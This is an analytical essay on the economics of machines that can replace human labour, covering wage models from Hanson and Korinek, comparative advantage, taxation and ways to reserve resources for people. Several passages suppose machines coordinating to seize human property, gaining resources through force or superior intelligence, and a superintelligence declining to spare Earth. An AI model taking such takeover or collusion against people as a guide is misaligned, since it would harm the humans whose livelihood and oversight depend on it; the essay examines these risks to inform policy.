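Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is the economy's output, A its general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K all other capital. The exponents set how much each input contributes. Labour is the sum of people's work and the work of machines that can replace them. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker adds to output, which is αY / L.

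While such machines cost too much to build, only people supply labour, and wages rise with output per person. Once machines are cheap enough, investors build them until each earns just enough to cover its owner's costs:

wage = P × (i + d)

If a machine that does one person's work costs $10,000, interest is 5% a year, and the price of new machines halves every two years (a rate of about 35% a year), the wage for that work is about $4,000 a year. This equals the interest on the machine's price plus its yearly loss in value. Two years later, the wage is $2,000. Hanson warns that wages could fall below what people need to live.

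Yet in the same model the economy grows at 45% a year instead of 4.3%, and people's incomes can rise rapidly if they keep a constant share of the capital. The wage forecast depends heavily on computers getting cheaper every year, which is not guaranteed, since memory prices have recently risen.

### A worked example of comparative advantage

A low wage does little harm if everything people need gets cheaper, but it becomes dangerous when people and machines both need something that stays scarce. Suppose a person needs 10 units of energy a year to live (counting food, heat and so on) and produces goods worth 20. At a price of 1 per unit, living costs 10 and the person has 10 left over. Somebody then invents a machine that turns 10 units of energy into goods worth 100. If anyone can build more of these machines and energy is their only cost, their owners bid for energy until it costs 10 a unit.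 The person still earns 20, but living now costs 100.

Economists often reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo explained in 1817. Even a machine that is better at every job should leave some jobs to people. Suppose the machine earns 100 a year designing chips. Sorting its owner's records would take it a quarter of the year, so the owner would lose 25 in designs. A person needs the whole year to sort the records and will do it for 20. The owner saves 5 and the person earns 20 instead of nothing, but 20 buys only two of the ten units of energy the person needs.

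The wage can't go above 25 either, because the owner would then have the machine do the sorting. The economist Pascual Restrepo generalised this result in a 2025 paper, *We Won't Be Missed*. He finds that if computers can do all valuable work, wages settle at the value of the computing that would replace the worker, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

In the example, owning energy protects a person. The table shows what each person has left after paying for ten units, with a wage of 20 both before and after the machines arrive.

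| Units of energy owned | Left over at a price of 1 | Left over at a price of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −80 |
| 8 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 30 | 120 |

Someone who owns exactly the ten units of energy they need is unaffected by the higher price. Anyone who owns less loses, and anyone who owns more gains. Someone with no energy to sell could live on wages only by producing as much per unit of energy as the machine does, which is the same kind of contest as the one in which the competitor with the lowest R* wins.

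### The same result for a whole economy

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, treats people and machines alike, as things that use up resources to maintain themselves and supply work in return. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives a simple version:

Y = T^α × (Aₕ Lₕ + Aₘ Lₘ)^(1−α)

Here T is something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are the amounts of work one person and one machine do. Machines multiply until one more would add just enough output to cover its upkeep. A person who does a quarter as much work as a machine then earns a quarter of a machine's upkeep.

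Suppose half of all output goes to the owners of land, machines cost as much to maintain as people but do four times the work, and the land could support 100 people on their own. Korinek's equation then gives these long-run numbers:

| Owners of the land | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines in use | 100 | 0 |
| People | 133 | 67 |
| People and machines, half each | 93 | 218 |
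| Machines | 0 | 400 |

If people own all the land, the machines allow a third more people to live, or the same number to live better. Wages cover only a quarter of the cost of living, and rent on the land covers the rest. If the machines own the land, wages are even lower and people die out. This could happen even if the machines legally owned nothing, because a few human landowners who spent all their rent on more machines would have the same effect on everyone else.

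The last row describes an economy that works without people. Korinek calls this an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business). Companies in it would not need people as customers, contrary to common belief, because machines that buy electricity and processors are customers too.

Korinek also proves that if machines keep improving, human wages and the human population fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds. The first is that people own everything, including the machines. The second is that machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into what people consume. The third is that machines need something only human labour can provide. Each of the main replies to the Malthusian argument relies on one of these conditions or on the claim that nothing important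 will stay scarce.

In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) uses horses as a precedent. They did essential work for people for centuries, until tractors replaced them on farms. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, but they owned no pasture to support themselves when demand for their work fell.

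The same talk is less convincing as evidence that machines already take a large share of the economy. Korinek assigns 18% of American spending in 2018 to machines because it was investment, and 68% to people because it was consumption. But the 18% covers all private investment, including new houses.

### Could wages recover?

If people or machines can produce more of the scarce resource, its price can't rise far. When new solar farms can supply energy at 1.5 a unit, machines can't push the price above 1.5 for long, and the person in the example can live on 15 out of a wage of 20. More machines might also build more solar farms. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* considers growth that AI speeds up until land or energy limits it. The world uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, and about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew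 as fast as output in Hanson's model, it would match that sunlight in about 20 years. Greater efficiency would delay this, and panels in space would raise the limit, but neither would remove the limit.

Wages can also rise while machines take over most of the work. If output grows tenfold and workers' share of it falls from 60% to 12%, total wages double. Automation has raised average wages over the past two centuries. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AI able to replace people in every task could break this pattern, because earlier machines replaced them in only some tasks and made people's work on the rest more valuable.

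A few tasks might stay human because customers want a person to do them, as with nursing, live music or religious services. In Hanson's model, if people spend a constant share of their income on such work, even a small one, wages rise with the economy again. When he sets the exponent for human-only jobs at 0.05, one fifth of labour's original contribution, output still doubles every 27 months.

This reply is weak because the customers need something to pay with. If 100 people owned no energy and earned their living by cutting one another's hair, money would move among them, but no energy would come in. At least some of their customers would have to own energy, or own machines that earn enough to buy it. A preference for human work can spread wealth from rich people to poorer ones, but it can't help if people as a whole have lost their share, unless machines also pay for human work.

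### The winners could compensate the losers

Adding one more machine to the labour market lowers the wage of everyone who does similar work. In a simple model with constant returns, owners of capital and land gain exactly what those workers lose, in addition to what the machine produces. If 100 workers each lose 0.2, the owners gain 20 without doing anything to earn it. A government could therefore transfer that 20 from the owners to the workers, leaving both groups as well off as before, with the machine's output left over.

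Korinek and Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that, under plausible conditions, a government could compensate the losers through taxes that, unlike most, don't discourage whatever they fall on. Their argument depends on taxing things in fixed supply. If machines make labour as easy to multiply as any other product, the benefits of further progress go to the owners of whatever nobody can multiply, such as land. A 60% tax on land rent doesn't reduce the amount of land. The wiki article *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, written from the viewpoint of people who favour land taxes, treats this as an old argument about landlords applied to machines.

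The scarcity that endangers people also creates a good source of tax revenue. Whether anyone would collect it is a political question, and compensating people becomes harder to defend if the machines have claims of their own. Hanson preferred taxing uploads to banning them, but he noted that if each copy counted as a person, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

### Would machines respect people's property?

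A person who owns ten units of energy is safe only if nobody takes them. Optimists argue that machines would also need property law, because machines that trade rely on contracts and courts. Seizing people's land would show every machine that its own property might be next. Hanson made a similar argument about uploads. He wrote that short people don't band together to kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because blond people might be the next victims. He thought violence was more likely between groups that live apart, so he advised against confining uploads to separate places or treating them as slaves.

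This argument works only if nobody can tell in advance where the seizures would stop. People and machines are much easier to tell apart than short and tall people, so machines could agree to take from people and leave each other alone. In a close parallel from human history, American courts protected settlers' property while Native American tribes lost most of theirs. The tribes' land holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, partly through legal sales.

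Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists several ways machines could gain control of resources. Some are lawful, such as being more productive or more patient than people. Others bypass the market, such as using force or using superior intelligence to extract payments. His example is the computer virus. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, treat the question of which institutions such an economy would need as open. Courts would also have to work out how to punish a program that can copy itself, a problem Brin raised.

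### Does competition leave room for generosity?

Machines might leave people enough to live on, because people need so little compared with what an advanced machine economy could produce. In a 2024 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to a version of this argument that concerns sunlight. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligent AI that captured the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth its share. Yudkowsky replied that the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who asks. He also rejected the argument from comparative advantage, because an AI that could gain by trading with people might gain more by replacing them.

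Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that the essay's title says superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight, while the essay mainly shows that trade wouldn't make them do so. They might have other reasons to. Other critics, including the researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, have argued that an AI with a very slight concern for people would keep them alive because doing so would take so few of its resources. A weak motive would be enough, but whether an AI would have it depends on how people train it.

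Even a machine with that motive might lose out to machines without it. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a population in which some members devote part of their resources to things like humour, love and art, while others put everything into growth. The second group, which he thought might not be conscious, gradually takes over. AI Impacts also raises the possibility that only AI systems without consciousness would be cheap enough to compete. Bostrom concluded that avoiding such outcomes might require a "singleton", a single authority at the top with the power to control evolution.

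How much generosity competition would allow depends on what it costs. Suppose two groups of machines start out equal and can grow at 10% a year, but one gives up some of its growth:

| Share of growth given up | Time until the other group has 99% of the total |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 500 years |
| One part in 2.2 billion | More than 100 billion years |

The Sun will last only about 5 billion more years, so competition alone wouldn't eliminate machines that let Earth keep its sunlight. Bostrom's argument is much stronger against habits that use a lot of resources than against those that use few.

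But sparing Earth is a small sacrifice only for machines that already have the rest of the solar system. When machines first spread, Earth would be most of what they could reach, and leaving half of it to people might halve their growth. A group that held back could also reach everywhere else after its rivals. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) examines such a race among colonists spreading from star to star. Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Over time, selection leaves the frontier to colonists who travel at the highest speed they can sustain.

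In Hanson's model, colonists can leave large resources unused behind the colonization front, including isolated star systems like ours, because those who fall behind rush to catch up and skip slow projects. But in two of the cases he analysed, colonists do best to stay at home until growth there slows, which would be bad for people because they share the home system.

A colonist who wants to be generous could expand first and give later without losing much speed, but people on Earth can't wait for that. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate before they spread out. If they agree on rules early and can enforce them, selection has much less influence over what they do.

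### Ways to reserve resources for people

Ownership is the simplest protection, but most people own too little. The poorer half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth, so governments would have to hand out land, shares or rights to energy before wages collapsed. They might also have to forbid people to sell these assets. Korinek calls a version of this a "human reservation", in which people receive restricted property rights.

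Competition would weaken people's position as owners even without theft. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth, machines or their owners hold the other 10%, and everyone earns a 10% return. People spend half of what they earn, while the machines reinvest everything. The two groups are equally rich after about 47 years, and after a century people own only 8% of all wealth. Their wealth has still grown about 130-fold, so they can buy far more of anything that machines can mass-produce. But if the price of land rises in line with total wealth, they can afford only 8% of the land. People are therefore safer directly owning what they live on than relying on money or shares to buy it later.

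Quotas would reserve physical amounts for people, such as a fixed share of a region's farmland, water and electricity. Governments would have to check who was actually using each supply. In the energy example, the ten units that a household needs would be worth 100 to a machine's owner, who might offer an official or a landlord much of that to divert them. Owners of better machines could profitably offer larger bribes. Governments would also face pressure to shrink the quotas gradually, especially if a neighbouring country had already done so and attracted the machines.

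A tax on machines' use of energy would lower the price of energy for people. A machine can't pay more than 10 a unit including the tax, so if the government takes 8, the seller gets only 2. Living then costs a person 20, exactly the wage, and the government can also distribute the revenue. The owners of energy would lose money and lobby against the tax. The tax would also require meters that distinguish machines' use from people's, and cooperation among governments, because a country that charged 7 instead of 8 could attract other countries' machines. Land can't move, so a tax on land rent should withstand competition between countries better than a tax on computing.

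Governments would also have to decide when to tax the machines. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, compares taxing autonomous AI systems to harvesting a natural resource. Suppose these systems are worth 1,000 and grow by 10% a year. A government could take 100 every year without shrinking them, or wait 20 years and then take about 670 a year. But people who can't live on their wages need the money now, and 20 years of untaxed growth would give the machines or their owners far more power to refuse to pay.

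A government that collects most of its revenue from machines depends less on its citizens. Oil has had this effect in several countries, where rulers could pay for an army without taxing anybody's wages. Norway avoided it, but was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This is a reason to establish people's claims while governments still need their work and taxes.

Limits on copying would address the Malthusian argument most directly, because wages fall to upkeep only if machines can multiply freely. Such limits require something close to the complete, central control of reproduction that Müller and colleagues want. They also become harder to enforce the better they work, because unlicensed copies become more profitable. If a cap keeps energy at 2 a unit, each machine uses 20 worth of energy a year to produce goods worth 100, so an unlicensed copy earns its owner 80. Without a cap,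 an additional copy earns nothing. Hanson expected that if some countries banned copying, others would develop it, and that people might do it secretly even under a world government.

Developers could also reduce the conflict by building machines that run on resources people can't use. Korinek includes steering technological progress among his policy options, and his second condition suggests this as a goal for it. Solar power in space, which Bardi expects machines to seek, would be one such resource. But if grid power were cheaper, a company that kept its machines in orbit would lose business to one that used the grid, so this option would also need a tax or a rule.
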